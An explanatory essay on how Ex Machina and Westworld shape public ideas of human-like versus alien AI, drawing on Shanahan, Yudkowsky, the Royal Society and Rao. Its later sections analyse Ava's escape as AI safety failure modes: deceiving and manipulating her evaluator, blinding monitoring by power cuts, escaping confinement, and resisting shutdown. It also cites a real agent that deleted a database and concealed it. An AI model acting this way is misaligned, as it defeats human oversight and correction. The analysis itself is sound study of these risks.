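# Ex Machina, Westworld and public intuitions about human-like and alien machine minds

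## The two stories and the idea of a space of possible minds

Most people get their first picture of an artificial mind from films and television series, which usually show a person in a machine's body. It has a face, talks, and wants things that people want, such as freedom or revenge. The neuroscientist Anil Seth lists many such figures in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, from the golem of Jewish legend through *Frankenstein* to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two later examples are *Ex Machina* (2014), a film by the British writer and director Alex Garland, and *Westworld*, a series that ran on the American channel HBO from 2016 to 2022. AI researchers, philosophers and critics disagree about whether such stories mislead audiences about the risks of real AI. Much of the disagreement depends on what "human-like" means and how many kinds of mind there could be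 besides ours.

### Ex Machina and Westworld

Caleb, the young programmer at the centre of *Ex Machina*, works for Bluebook, which The New Atlantis' *Mind Games* likens to a mixture of Google and Facebook. He wins a staff lottery for a stay with its founder, Nathan, on a remote mountain estate, and learns only later that Nathan picked him. Nathan introduces him to Ava, a robot with a woman's face and transparent limbs, and gives him a week to judge whether she is conscious. Caleb interviews her through a glass wall while Nathan watches by camera, and he grows attached to her. Ava warns him not to trust Nathan. PRI's *Ex Machina director Alex Garland says love your robot* (2018) says that Caleb must then decide where his loyalty lies. Nathan tells him that Ava is one model in a series and that the next upgrade will wipe her memories, which amounts to death for the Ava Caleb knows. Caleb also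 finds the bodies of earlier models in Nathan's bedroom and discovers that Kyoko, the silent servant, is a robot too. He plans to let Ava out. She escapes, but Nathan dies and she leaves Caleb trapped inside.

*Westworld* has a larger cast and a slower plot. Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy based the series on Michael Crichton's 1973 film of the same name. Rich guests pay to visit a theme park that imitates the American West and is populated by "hosts", androids that pass for people. Each host follows a loop, a scripted routine that restarts when it ends or when a guest kills the host. Guests may shoot or rape the hosts, and technicians then repair the bodies, wipe the memories and restart the loops. Then the park's founder, Robert Ford, adds a software update that lets traces of the old memories return. Dolores, a rancher's daughter, begins to recall her earlier lives and to follow an inner voice,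 and at the end of the first season she turns a gun on the park's owners. Maeve, who runs the brothel, wakes on the repair table, works out what she is, and bullies two technicians into raising the setting that controls her general intelligence. Later seasons follow the hosts into the world outside the park.

### Sloman's space and Shanahan's map

Ava, Dolores and Maeve are three imagined points in what the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman called the space of possible minds in the title of a 1984 paper. The science writer Philip Ball quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds* (2022). In Ball's account, Sloman begins by observing that an infant's mind differs from an adult's, that a mouse's differs from a chimpanzee's, and that two identical computers differ once they run different programs. Sloman concluded that no single boundary separates things with minds from things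 without. He expected the space to have many breaks and "not two but many extremes", rather than form a smooth scale. He wanted researchers to list what different systems can do and then explain which mechanisms let them do it, instead of arguing over whether a thermostat has a mind.

Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in the space existing minds, extraterrestrial minds, minds that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every kind of AI that anyone might build. Human minds fill very little of it. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, gives a short proof that the space is infinite. The proof treats each mind as a program, which is a string of binary digits and therefore a whole number. If a mind's favourite number is N, a copy whose favourite number is N + 1 knows something different, so it counts as a new mind. This step can be repeated forever, which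 gives a countable infinity of minds. By comparison, roughly 100 billion humans have ever lived, all with much the same body and brain.

The proof works if we grant that minds are programs, but it shows little about how much minds can differ, because two minds that differ only in a favourite number are almost alike. The size of the space also doesn't determine which parts of it engineers will reach. Engineers who start from human language or the human brain may never build a mind very different from ours.

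Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London who has also worked at Google DeepMind, mapped the space of possible minds and advised on *Ex Machina*. In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), he says that Garland wrote to him unexpectedly to say that his 2010 book, *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, had helped to crystallise the ideas in the script. He reckons that the script was 95% done when he first saw it, and says he corrected only a few small phrases. He also told Colin Smith, of Imperial's press office, that his main influence came through the book, before Garland wrote the screenplay. Shanahan uses the term "Garland test" for the test in the film, in which Nathan shows Caleb the robot and asks whether he still feels that she is conscious. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, the judge cannot see the machine.

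That term appeared in print in Shanahan's 2016 essay "Conscious Exotica". In *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, Shanahan explains that he wrote the essay to confront the thought that something could be so unlike us that we could never know whether it was conscious. His map has two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. The second is how far words such as "awareness", "sensation" and "emotion" apply to a thing. A human is high on both axes and a brick is at the bottom of both, with the cat, the octopus and the bee in between.

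Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, rates the octopus as only mildly exotic, although it seems a good candidate for an alien on Earth. A diver can follow an octopus, look it in the eye and put new objects within its reach. People who do this for years tend to become convinced that the animal has experiences, and scientific opinion has moved the same way. Reviewers for the British government concluded with high confidence that octopuses meet seven of eight criteria for sentience, and in 2022 Parliament recognised their sentience in law.

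A chatbot is harder to place. Its core is a large language model, a program that gets most of its skill from pretraining, the first stage of training, where it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of mostly human writing. Its fluency is human-like, but nearly everything else about it is not. It has no body. It computes each fragment separately, and an operator could pause it for a year between two fragments without changing the answer. For such reasons Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, judges chatbots more exotic than the bee. He puts them at the edge of an empty region he calls the "void of inscrutability", where a thing would be highly conscious and utterly unlike us. He was writing about the plain text chatbots of early 2024, and explicitly excluded the tools, reasoning and memory across conversations that newer systems have.

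Shanahan leaves that region empty on philosophical rather than empirical grounds. He follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that words for consciousness get their meaning from interactions between creatures who share a world. On this view, if nobody could ever make sense of what a thing does, those words don't apply to it, and it belongs down by the brick however complex its behaviour. Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like to be a bat, thought that there are facts about experience which no human language can express. Anyone who sides with Nagel will allow that the region may be occupied. Shanahan grants that the diagram is "philosophically problematic" and says its purpose is rhetorical.

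Ava does not appear on the map, but she could be placed close to the human on both axes. She has a body and shares a world with Caleb, so she meets Shanahan's condition for even raising the question of consciousness, which a plain chatbot fails. Garland has also said that he considers her sentient. However, her brain is a lump of gel that Nathan trained on Bluebook's data and on video from hacked phones. If inner workings count as much as behaviour, she belongs much lower on the human-likeness axis, and a single axis cannot show both positions.

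### Four kinds of likeness, and ability

A mind can resemble ours in appearance, behaviour, inner workings or motives, and any of these resemblances can occur without the others. A shop mannequin resembles us only in appearance. Film-makers have the most control over appearance. Garland told PRI that he kept gold, bare metal and white plastic out of Ava's design because each reminded people of an earlier film robot. A chatbot has almost no appearance, but it converses very much like a person, while its inner workings are, in Shanahan's words, "radically exotic".

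A mind can also work like a human's while producing almost no human behaviour. People with locked-in syndrome are awake and thinking, but so paralysed that doctors have sometimes had to use a brain scanner to communicate with them. A dog has motives much like ours, such as wanting food, company and safety, but doesn't look or talk like us. A system can also talk about a motive without having it. If a simple chatbot says it wants to go on existing, Shanahan regards this as role play, because the chatbot has no body, personal history or autobiographical memory that would make up a self worth preserving.

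Ability is different from all four. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through brute-force search that, as *Behaviourism's Revenge* points out, no human could hope to emulate. A toddler is human in all four respects but cannot play chess. When the technicians in *Westworld* raise Maeve's intelligence, her face doesn't change and she still wants to get out. "Superintelligence", the usual word for an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, also describes ability and doesn't specify how human or strange such a system would be.

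A human-like mind resembles ours in at least one of the four respects, so the term is vague unless the writer specifies which respects. An alien mind is one whose inner workings or motives differ greatly from ours, however human it looks or sounds. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, such as feelings or ambitions, to something that is not human. People do this to cars and printers, mostly without harm, but it causes trouble when it leads them to expect behaviour the thing will not produce.

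### Feeling, thinking and wanting the wrong thing

Ava is clever and, if Garland is right, she also feels. Viewers tend to assume that intelligence and feeling go together because they do in people. Shanahan defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments. A satnav can only find routes, while a person who has just moved to a foreign city can find the way, learn the shops and cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. Sentience is the capacity to feel. A dog yelps when someone treads on its paw because it hurts, whereas a smoke alarm goes off without feeling anything. Shanahan thinks an AI could be aware of its surroundings and understand them without having emotions or being able to suffer. Psychologists who study mind perception, meaning how far people credit a thing with a mind, draw a similar line between agency (thinking and acting) and experience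 (feeling).

An AI can go wrong without having feelings. Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its makers did not intend and would not approve of. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns a point for every gram of dust it sucks up, and learns to empty its bag onto the carpet and vacuum up the same dust again. It does this because it earns more points that way, not out of malice, even though its owner wanted a clean floor.

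An instrumental goal is something sought because it helps with almost any other aim. For example, someone saving for a boat and someone funding a cat shelter both want money, and both want to stay out of prison. Yampolskiy summarises an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that very capable machines would acquire resources and protect themselves for similar reasons. He also reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If both are right, a machine with alien aims might still resist being switched off, which from the outside would look much like Ava's wish to live.

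### What the disagreement is about

Some people think stories like these teach false intuitions, because audiences learn to expect human motives, such as resentment or a longing for freedom, from machines that may not have them. Others reply that the stories are right about the central danger, which is that a capable system whose makers misjudge its aims may deceive them and escape their control, whatever it looks like. A third group holds that Ava and Dolores represent people, including women and servants under the power of rich men, and that nobody should read the stories as forecasts about machines.

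These views differ on three questions. The first is whether fiction changes what people believe about AI, since a misleading film does little damage if nobody believes it. The second is whether real AI systems are human-like or alien, and in which of the four respects. The third is whether a story can convey a mind that is both alien and more able than ours, since it needs characters that an audience can follow.

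## The view that human-like characters teach false intuitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, reports that when he brings up advanced AI, people respond more than half the time by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He thinks this habit is harmful, and in a 2003 talk he named it generalization from fictional evidence, which means drawing conclusions about the real world from invented events. In 2007 he wrote an essay explaining how it happens.

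### Invented events as evidence

The essay begins by arguing that a storyteller has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster who doesn't know what will happen can put 60% on one outcome, 30% on another and the rest on things she hasn't thought of. Yudkowsky shows why with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship carrying a sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Nobody could follow such a scene for long, so the storyteller settles on the sword, makes another choice in the next line, and reaches the end without ever saying "I don't know".

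Each detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true. In *Ex Machina*, the first machine with human-level intelligence has a human-like body, one man builds it in private, it is sentient, it wants to get out, and it deceives someone to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five details has a 50% chance of coming true and that none affects the others. The chance of all five is then 0.5^5, or about 3%. Even at 80% each, it is only about 33%. The story doesn't feel this unlikely to viewers, because they see the five details together and remember them under one title.

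Five yes-or-no details allow 32 different stories, and a film shows one of them. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to people who ask whether AIs will really put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*. He calls that a 100-bit proposition, where each bit is one yes-or-no choice, so the film is one of 2 to the power of 100 possibilities. Narrowing these to four would take 98 bits of evidence. This narrowing is nearly all the work of forecasting, and people skip it when they start by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true.

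The arithmetic counts against treating the film as a forecast, but not against any single idea in it. A viewer who remembers only that a machine might deceive the person testing it needs only one detail to be right, not all five. The details of a story are also seldom independent. A machine that wants to get out is more likely to deceive someone, which raises the chance of all five details together above 3%, though never above the chance of the least likely one. The other 97% also includes outcomes much worse than the film's.

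Authors also choose events for drama. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly died out, with no warning and nothing to replace it. Bostrom thought this much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots, but it would be no fun to watch. These errors don't cancel out over many films, because the films all favour events that hold an audience.

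The last step is that people remember films as precedents. One person says "suppose we build a very smart AI" and another replies that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might bring up the fall of an Italian city-state. Hardly anyone takes a film for prophecy. As Yudkowsky points out, people who had watched the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. Yudkowsky once treated a novel as a precedent himself. In a discussion of brain implants, someone cited a Vernor Vinge character who had them and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was fictional.

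These anecdotes make it plausible that people reason this way, but it takes surveys and experiments to find out how many do and how far it shifts their beliefs.

### Reading a machine as a person

A viewer who knows that the events of *Ex Machina* are fictional could still take Ava as a picture of how a machine thinks. In his 2008 essay *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky explains why that picture comes so easily. Science-fiction fans use the title phrase for aliens that think like present-day English speakers, even if their bodies are pure crystal. The only complicated minds our ancestors had to predict were other people's, and they did it by putting themselves in the other person's place and asking what they would do, which Yudkowsky calls "empathic inference". This works among humans because a species that reproduces sexually has to share one basic brain design. It fails for a mind that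 has emotions we have never felt, or lacks ones we have, and we may get no warning that it has failed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known example comes from pulp magazines, whose covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artist found the woman attractive and mistook his own reaction for a fact about her, though a giant insect would have no reason to share it. Bostrom quotes the example and adds that an AI's motives could be far less human than an alien's, since the alien would at least have evolved.

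In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. He thinks two AI designs could differ more than a person and a petunia do, so he distrusts any sentence that begins "all minds" or "no minds". Even among minds whose design fits in a trillion bits, such a sentence has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be wrong.

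Yudkowsky had pointed out that people and petunias share a piece of molecular machinery that evolution has preserved for two billion years. Phil Goetz, a reader who accepted that the space of possible minds is very large, objected that every English document contains the word "the", which doesn't make *Hamlet* resemble a restaurant menu.

Yudkowsky's warning against assuming that an AI will long for freedom also means that his own side can't assume it won't. He wants people to argue from how a particular mind works. By that rule, Ava's wishes are not evidence for or against a real machine having similar wishes.

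### Five errors

Critics of film AI complain about several specific beliefs, and these depend on different kinds of likeness.

One such intuition is that the danger begins when the machine "wakes up". Coyle and Bahr (2026), in *AI might be watching you*, cite *The Terminator*, in which a military computer system called Skynet becomes sentient and starts a nuclear war when humans try to shut it down. Dolores's awakening in *Westworld* follows the same pattern. The intuition rests on the assumption that machines resemble humans in their inner workings, so that a machine that becomes clever gains feelings and a will of its own at the same time. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* counters this with the example of a driverless car. If the car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car feels anything.

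The AISafety.info article *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?* grants that the idea of an AI waking up is partly right. A new system may be much more capable than the one before it. Developers are building systems that act with less supervision, and these systems are learning more about what they are and how people train them. A system that had behaved well for strategic reasons could also suddenly stop. But there is no reason to expect all these changes at once, or to expect consciousness to cause them. People who wait for a machine to wake up may therefore be looking for the wrong sign, and proof that it feels nothing would falsely reassure them.

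Another belief is that the machine wants freedom or revenge, which assumes it has human motives. Audiences readily understand why Dolores would want revenge and why Ava would want to leave, though some critics say nothing in how Ava was made gives her a reason to escape. The Future of Life Institute's counterexample is a hydroelectric dam whose builders flood an anthill even though they don't hate ants. If a machine's motives are like the builders', its lack of anger doesn't make it safe, and apologizing to it or granting it rights wouldn't remove the danger.

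Such a machine might still resist being switched off, for the instrumental reasons that Omohundro gave. A viewer of *Ex Machina* would then have predicted its behaviour correctly but its motive wrongly. The mistake would matter because the motive determines what could stop the machine. An angry person may forgive and relent, but a machine that resists in order to finish a task will keep resisting for as long as it has the task.

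Film machines also tend to think at human speed and on a human scale. Ava has one body and holds one conversation at a time. This assumes that machines work like human brains, which are limited by the speed of nerve cells and which nobody can copy. If Ava thought a hundred times faster than a person, her week with Caleb would give her the equivalent of almost two years to plan. *Westworld* partly avoids the error in its third season, when copies of Dolores's mind occupy several bodies. If real machines are fast and easy to copy, any safety plan that relies on people noticing trouble and stepping in may be too slow.

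The fourth error is the belief that one hero can defeat the machine. For that to be possible, the machine must look human, or at least have a single body that someone can shoot or lock up, and it must be no more capable than its opponent. The Future of Life Institute says that a misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection, and could pay or manipulate people to do physical work for it. In that case there may be no final battle, and the precautions that matter are those people take before switching the system on. *Ex Machina* doesn't make this mistake, since Nathan dies and Caleb ends up locked in.

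Finally, many stories suggest that kindness or cruelty decides a machine's loyalty. In *Westworld*, the guests' cruelty gives the hosts their reason to revolt. But gratitude and resentment help people who live in groups to cooperate, and a machine without a history of living in groups may have neither. If so, the way an owner treats the machine would not affect whether it turns on them, though cruelty to a machine that could suffer would still be wrong. *Ex Machina* is the better guide here, because Ava abandons Caleb even though he is kind to her. The assumption may be partly true of systems that learn from human writing, since they could pick up human responses to good and bad treatment.

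Only the fourth error depends on the machine having a body, so making the robot look stranger wouldn't correct the others. HAL 9000 has no human body, but audiences still see him as a frightened and treacherous crew member.

### Why film-makers keep making machines human

In *Humanoids of Star Trek*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives the simplest reason why aliens on screen look human. When the original series went into production in the 1960s, computer graphics weren't good enough for film, so human actors had to play the aliens. An alien that the audience only needed to hear could be as odd as a pool of tar, but one that had to interact with people on screen needed a human shape.

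Better graphics have loosened that limit, but audiences still need motives they can follow. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, published in November 2018, uses *Westworld* as its example. Viewers identify easily with the hosts because they are watching human actors express human emotions in familiar plots of escape and self-discovery. The report adds that people think of humans as the most intelligent animals, so they model any other intelligent being on themselves, as they did with gods and angels. It also says that people imagine machines doing human jobs, such as C-3PO's work as a translator and diplomat in *Star Wars*, so they picture metal versions of the people who do those jobs now.

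Financial incentives have the same effect. The report quotes Lana Wachowski, co-director of *The Matrix*, complaining that studios approve new films on the basis of past ones. It also notes that the *Terminator* franchise has been shaping the public's idea of AI since 1984.

The novelist and former film critic John Scalzi, in *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI*, traces the characters back much further, to the monsters of myth and literature. He thinks C-3PO has far more in common with Frankenstein's monster than with a steam engine or a loom. He compares the machines of *The Matrix*, which feed on human hosts, to vampires. He likens the Terminator to a golem, a made creature that cannot depart from the mission written into it, and the talking operating system in *Her* to Galatea, the statue that came to life for the sculptor who loved it. Scalzi thinks writers borrowed from monsters because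 they had no other model for a thinking machine. Inventors had built mechanical figures since Hero of Alexandria's puppets in the first century, but none of those figures could think.

Ava fits this lineage well, as part Galatea and part Frankenstein's creature, a woman whose maker intends to replace her. But some of the old monsters mislead less than others. A golem bears no grudge and is dangerous because it follows its instructions exactly, which is closer to misalignment than revenge is. In his 2024 essay, Scalzi also judged the chatbots of the time less intelligent than a chicken. Later systems have made that comparison obsolete, but his account of where film characters come from doesn't depend on it.

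### The Royal Society's case

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, prepared its report with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The two organisations held four workshops in 2017 and 2018 for more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers. Shanahan was one of the speakers. The report concludes that exaggerated hopes and fears and too much emphasis on humanoid machines can distort public debate and may affect research, funding and regulation.

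The report argues that talk of humanoid robots could draw attention away from existing problems that are harder to turn into a gripping story, such as biased automated decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. It also argues that a debate about jobs goes wrong if it considers only robots that replace workers one for one. It warns that false fears could lead governments to regulate too heavily or to regulate something that doesn't need it, while false hopes could feed a bubble that damages public trust when it bursts. The report also objects to the way *Ex Machina* treats gender, since the film has a female robot's mind judged by a man whom Nathan chose partly because he would be attracted to her.

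Stories about machines don't have to be like this. Japanese fiction also gives AI a body, but more often presents it as a friend or a tool. According to the report, people most often portray AI with the Terminator in Britain and with Doraemon, a plump blue robot cat, in Japan.

The report summarizes expert discussion and doesn't measure how films affect audiences. It describes itself as a write-up rather than a systematic review, and it calls for more research on the influence of science fiction. Its timeline is also dated, because it stated in 2018 that much of what stories about AI describe was decades or even centuries away.

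The Royal Society fears that films make people worry about implausible machines and neglect the ordinary harms of existing ones, whereas Yudkowsky fears that films make a real danger look like entertainment, so that nobody takes it seriously. Both could be right about different viewers, but the two problems would need different corrections. A campaign to convince people that the Terminator is nonsense might ease the Royal Society's concern while making Yudkowsky's problem worse. The Royal Society's report does allow that frightening stories can be useful. At the workshop on nuclear power, some participants said that public fear had helped to build a concern for safety into the industry's culture.

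### Films as a way to start a discussion

People who bring up a film often say they only want to start a discussion, not offer evidence. The Royal Society itself suggests that AI researchers use well-known stories as a "common entry point" and then explain what is implausible about them. The Conversation's *4 films that show how humans can fortify* (2025) uses films to discuss how people should oversee AI. It compares them with real events of that summer, including one in which a Replit coding agent deleted a database, fabricated data and concealed what it had done.

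Yudkowsky replies that the opening example strongly shapes the discussion that follows. *The Matrix* makes people think of a war between humans and machines, so they ask who will win and who should, rather than how many kinds of mind engineers could build or how much depends on how the first ones start out. Journalists ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy. Choosing either would mean accepting the assumption that the future will resemble one of the two films.

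This reply works well against someone who argues only from a film, but less well against a teacher who starts with *Ex Machina* and then explains where it goes wrong. A simple check is whether the point still holds without the film. The Replit case passes because it happened, while "Remember what Ava did" fails because it depends on the film. Even so, films may influence which real cases people remember. An agent that hides its mistakes may be easier to remember than a loan program that turns down the wrong applicants, because the agent resembles Ava and makes a good story.

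### Rao's charge against the fear of superintelligence

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao argues that people who fear superintelligence are themselves anthropomorphising. He says they take a poorly defined human trait, such as intentionality, self-awareness or general intelligence, imagine a "super" version of it, and attribute that to a machine. He accepts that AI carries ordinary engineering risks, such as misread X-rays or faulty updates to self-driving cars, but rejects a special fear that applies only to AI.

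Rao thinks such a fear makes sense only if the machine has experiences (in Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be the machine) and its experience is richer or more powerful than ours in some way. He says the fearful skip the first condition and argue for the second from narrow measures. For example, they see a program plan many moves ahead at the board game Go and take this as a step towards a mind superior in everything. Rao objects that, by that standard, a printed bus timetable thinks a thousand moves ahead.

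He accepts that some machines might meet the first condition. He thinks an electronic copy of a salamander's brain might have experiences, and so might a robot whose body let it tell itself apart from the world. But he denies that a model trained on scraped internet data could, because he thinks such data isn't about a world in the way that an infant's field of vision is. He thinks we are about as likely to ever build a machine that deserves special fear as we are to discover that ghosts are real.

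Rao's argument is weakest at its first condition, which ties danger to experience and so repeats the "waking up" assumption. The Future of Life Institute notes that someone chased by a heat-seeking missile would not be reassured to hear that machines can't have goals. *Is AI safety about systems becoming malevolent or conscious?*, an earlier AISafety.info page, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the main concern is the ability to make good decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". A writer in *Skeptic* magazine likewise denies assuming that AI will be sentient or want power, and worries instead about the economic pressure to give more capable systems more autonomy. Rao's argument works against people who picture a giant human mind, but most of the people he is criticising say they don't picture AI that way.

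He has a better case against the leap from one skill to all of them, but a comment under his essay shows how to argue for the danger without it. The commenter imagines software that runs essentially the same algorithms as the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann, a hundred times faster, and can copy itself until there are billions of such minds. This scenario requires only faster and more numerous versions of a mind that has already existed, not a "super" version of a vague trait. The idea isn't nonsense, though engineers may or may not be able to build such software.

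Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes a more modest version of Rao's charge, that people expect an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which evolution gave to primates like us. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals but have no clear dominance hierarchy. Machines never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals we give them.

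Yudkowsky would accept most of these premises, since he also traces human motives to evolution. He would dispute that a takeover requires a drive to dominate. If Omohundro is right, instrumental goals give a machine enough reason to take over without one. The article also assumes that makers can give a machine the goals they intend, but misalignment occurs when they can't. To support this assumption, the article cites Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm. Asimov invented that law for his stories, so the article also relies on fiction, though to calm people rather than frighten them.

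Another commenter on Rao's essay agrees with him that the imagined superintelligence is a monster made of exaggerated human traits, like the creature in *Alien*, but adds that it could still be a real danger. An idea from a monster story can turn out to be right, and the only way to find out is to look at how actual machines work.

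## The view that the stories get the central danger right

In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on a podcast and asked Kelsey Piper, a reporter who covers AI risk, whether the danger was "for real". Piper answered that the danger doesn't look much like *Terminator*, and that stories about robots that loathe humanity had damaged the field. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, thinks the honest answer was yes. People may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Those two possibilities, in skluug's view, make rogue AI a believable plot and are the reason to worry about it in real life.

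That argument fits any story about a powerful machine with the wrong aims, so it doesn't distinguish a well-observed film from a silly one. A more informative test is whether the plot depends on failures that safety researchers describe in their own work. *Ex Machina* does well on this test, though the way its building is wired is less convincing.

### Ava's test and escape

The test is rigged before Caleb arrives. Caleb works out that the lottery was a sham, and Nathan tells him that he wanted the most talented coder in the company, which is also a lie. On the last day, according to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, Nathan admits that he chose Caleb based on his search history, which showed "a good kid" with a moral compass, no family and no girlfriend. Nathan also all but admits that he based Ava's face on the pornography Caleb looked at.

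Caleb is a compromised evaluator. The result depends on his judgement alone, and Nathan, who built the machine, picked him because he would be easy to sway. Nathan also steers the method. Caleb worries that testing Ava by talking to her is like testing a chess computer by playing chess, which shows whether it makes good moves but not whether it knows what chess is. Nathan tells him to drop the textbook approach and say how he feels about her. A machine can pass that kind of test by manipulating the judge's feelings, whether or not it is conscious. The New Atlantis finds the set-up strange, because Nathan says Ava would easily pass for human if Caleb only heard her voice, so he had no need to invent a harder test and then cheat on it. Nathan explains at the end that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to get out.

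Ava, meanwhile, studies her examiner. In their second session she complains that friendship can't be one-sided, and Caleb tells her he is single and that his parents died in a car crash when he was 15. In the third she puts on a dress and says his "micro expressions", such as the way his eyes fix on her lips, show he is attracted to her. In the fifth she tests him, catches him lying about his favourite colour, and then asks what will happen to her if she fails his test.

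Researchers worry about a system that knows when people are evaluating it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an AI that learns its makers are checking whether it meets safety requirements. It might later take a "treacherous turn" and pursue its own goals once they stop monitoring it or it can overpower them. Ava, too, may know more than she admits. When Caleb tells her in the fourth session that he is there to test her, she claims she had no idea, but two sessions earlier she had remarked that he asks careful questions and studies her responses. A system can also deceive people without longing for freedom. The paper cites CICERO, a program that Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy, in which deceiving other players can help a player win.

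The power cuts give Ava time off camera. She charges her batteries from induction plates, and by reversing the flow she overloads the building's supply and shuts down the cameras and microphones. During a cut in the second session, she breaks off the small talk and warns Caleb not to trust anything Nathan tells him. When the power comes back, she is in the middle of a remark about listing the books they both know, so the recording shows a pleasant conversation with a gap in it. At dinner, Nathan asks what happened during the gap, the one part he couldn't see. Caleb says nothing did, so Nathan doesn't learn of the warning from him either.

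Nathan responds sensibly by installing a battery-powered camera that keeps recording during the power cuts, tearing up one of Ava's drawings in front of her as a distraction while he does it. Through the camera he hears Caleb and Ava plan to escape that night. But Caleb had suspected that Nathan might be watching during the cuts and had reprogrammed the doors the day before, so Nathan is wrong to think he still has time to stop the plan.

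In his review *A Mirror*, the science-fiction novelist Peter Watts admires the film but objects to its engineering. He writes that sticking a fork into a socket at home would blow one circuit out of a dozen, and asks why Nathan would run his entire installation through a single breaker. If Nathan left the weak spot there on purpose, Ava, who learned from the whole internet, should have been suspicious. Watts is right that the plot needs the single breaker and that it makes little sense. The underlying failure is more believable, because it requires only that a system has access to something its own monitoring depends on.

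Nathan's last mistake is to trust his containment. He relies on glass, keycards and a rule that every door locks when the power fails, so that nobody can open them by cutting the electricity. After Nathan passes out drunk, Caleb takes his card and reverses the rule. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists several ways a superintelligence might escape confinement. It could persuade or trick a gatekeeper, affect the outside world by a route the designers hadn't thought of, or pretend to malfunction so that someone temporarily lowers the barriers. Ava persuades Caleb, and she uses her charging plates in a way Nathan didn't plan for, to cause power cuts. This comes close to pretending to malfunction, since Nathan tells Caleb that the installers must have botched the generators.

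Once Ava is out of her room, Nathan orders her to go back and then to stop. She does neither, so he has to subdue her with a dumbbell bar. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) imagines people who know that a robot seeks power, draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. Nathan has spent far more money, but his orders are no more effective. Watts finds it odd that Nathan has no plan for a successful escape when escape is the point of the exercise. The New Atlantis suggests that he may have been counting on a failsafe that had already failed.

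Nathan also overlooked Kyoko. He calls her a "firewall against leaks" because she supposedly understands no English, and he talks freely in front of her. Neither man knows that she and Ava have met, and Kyoko is the first to stab Nathan, as he drags Ava back to her room. He had thought about what each robot could do alone, but nobody had checked what they might do together.

The film shows AI development on a smaller scale than in practice. Nathan works alone, so no colleague can question his choice of examiner or notice how much he drinks. Large companies employ many people who could, though they also have competitors and deadlines that Nathan doesn't. Ava has to carry her one lump of gel out through a door, but a copy of a software system could leave over a network. Before she leaves, she meets only Nathan, Caleb and Kyoko, while a chatbot may talk to millions of people from the day of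 its release. A viewer who took the film literally would focus on preventing escape, even though a machine might already have all the contact with the world that it needs.

### Whether Ava has a reason to leave

Soon after Ex Machina's British release, the journalist Geoff White (2015) argued in an article for Channel 4 that the film gives "a deeply misleading picture of the threat". He sees no logical reason for Ava to escape. A human prisoner would want to get out to pass on DNA, but Ava can't reproduce, and someone outside may discover and trap her. He thinks she would do better to stay in the house, impersonate the dead Nathan and run his giant company, perhaps for ever. White concludes that Nathan has built an artificial human, with human sentimentality, and that the film is therefore not about artificial intelligence.

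Nathan's next upgrade would erase Ava's memories. Overwriting her mind would hinder almost any aim she might have, whether to see the world or to prove theorems. This is Omohundro's point about instrumental goals, and it applies even to a mind without DNA or sentiment. *Extinction Risks from AI* likewise suggests that an AI might best achieve its goal by making sure it survives for a long time.

The reply is partly right, but it has two problems. First, Ava starts turning Caleb against Nathan in the second session, and Caleb doesn't tell her about the erasure until the sixth. She may have guessed by the fifth, when she asks whether someone might switch her off, but that is still after she starts working on Caleb. Second, she isn't the first model to want to leave. In Nathan's old recordings, an earlier one called Jade asks again and again why he won't let her out, and beats on the glass until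 her arms break.

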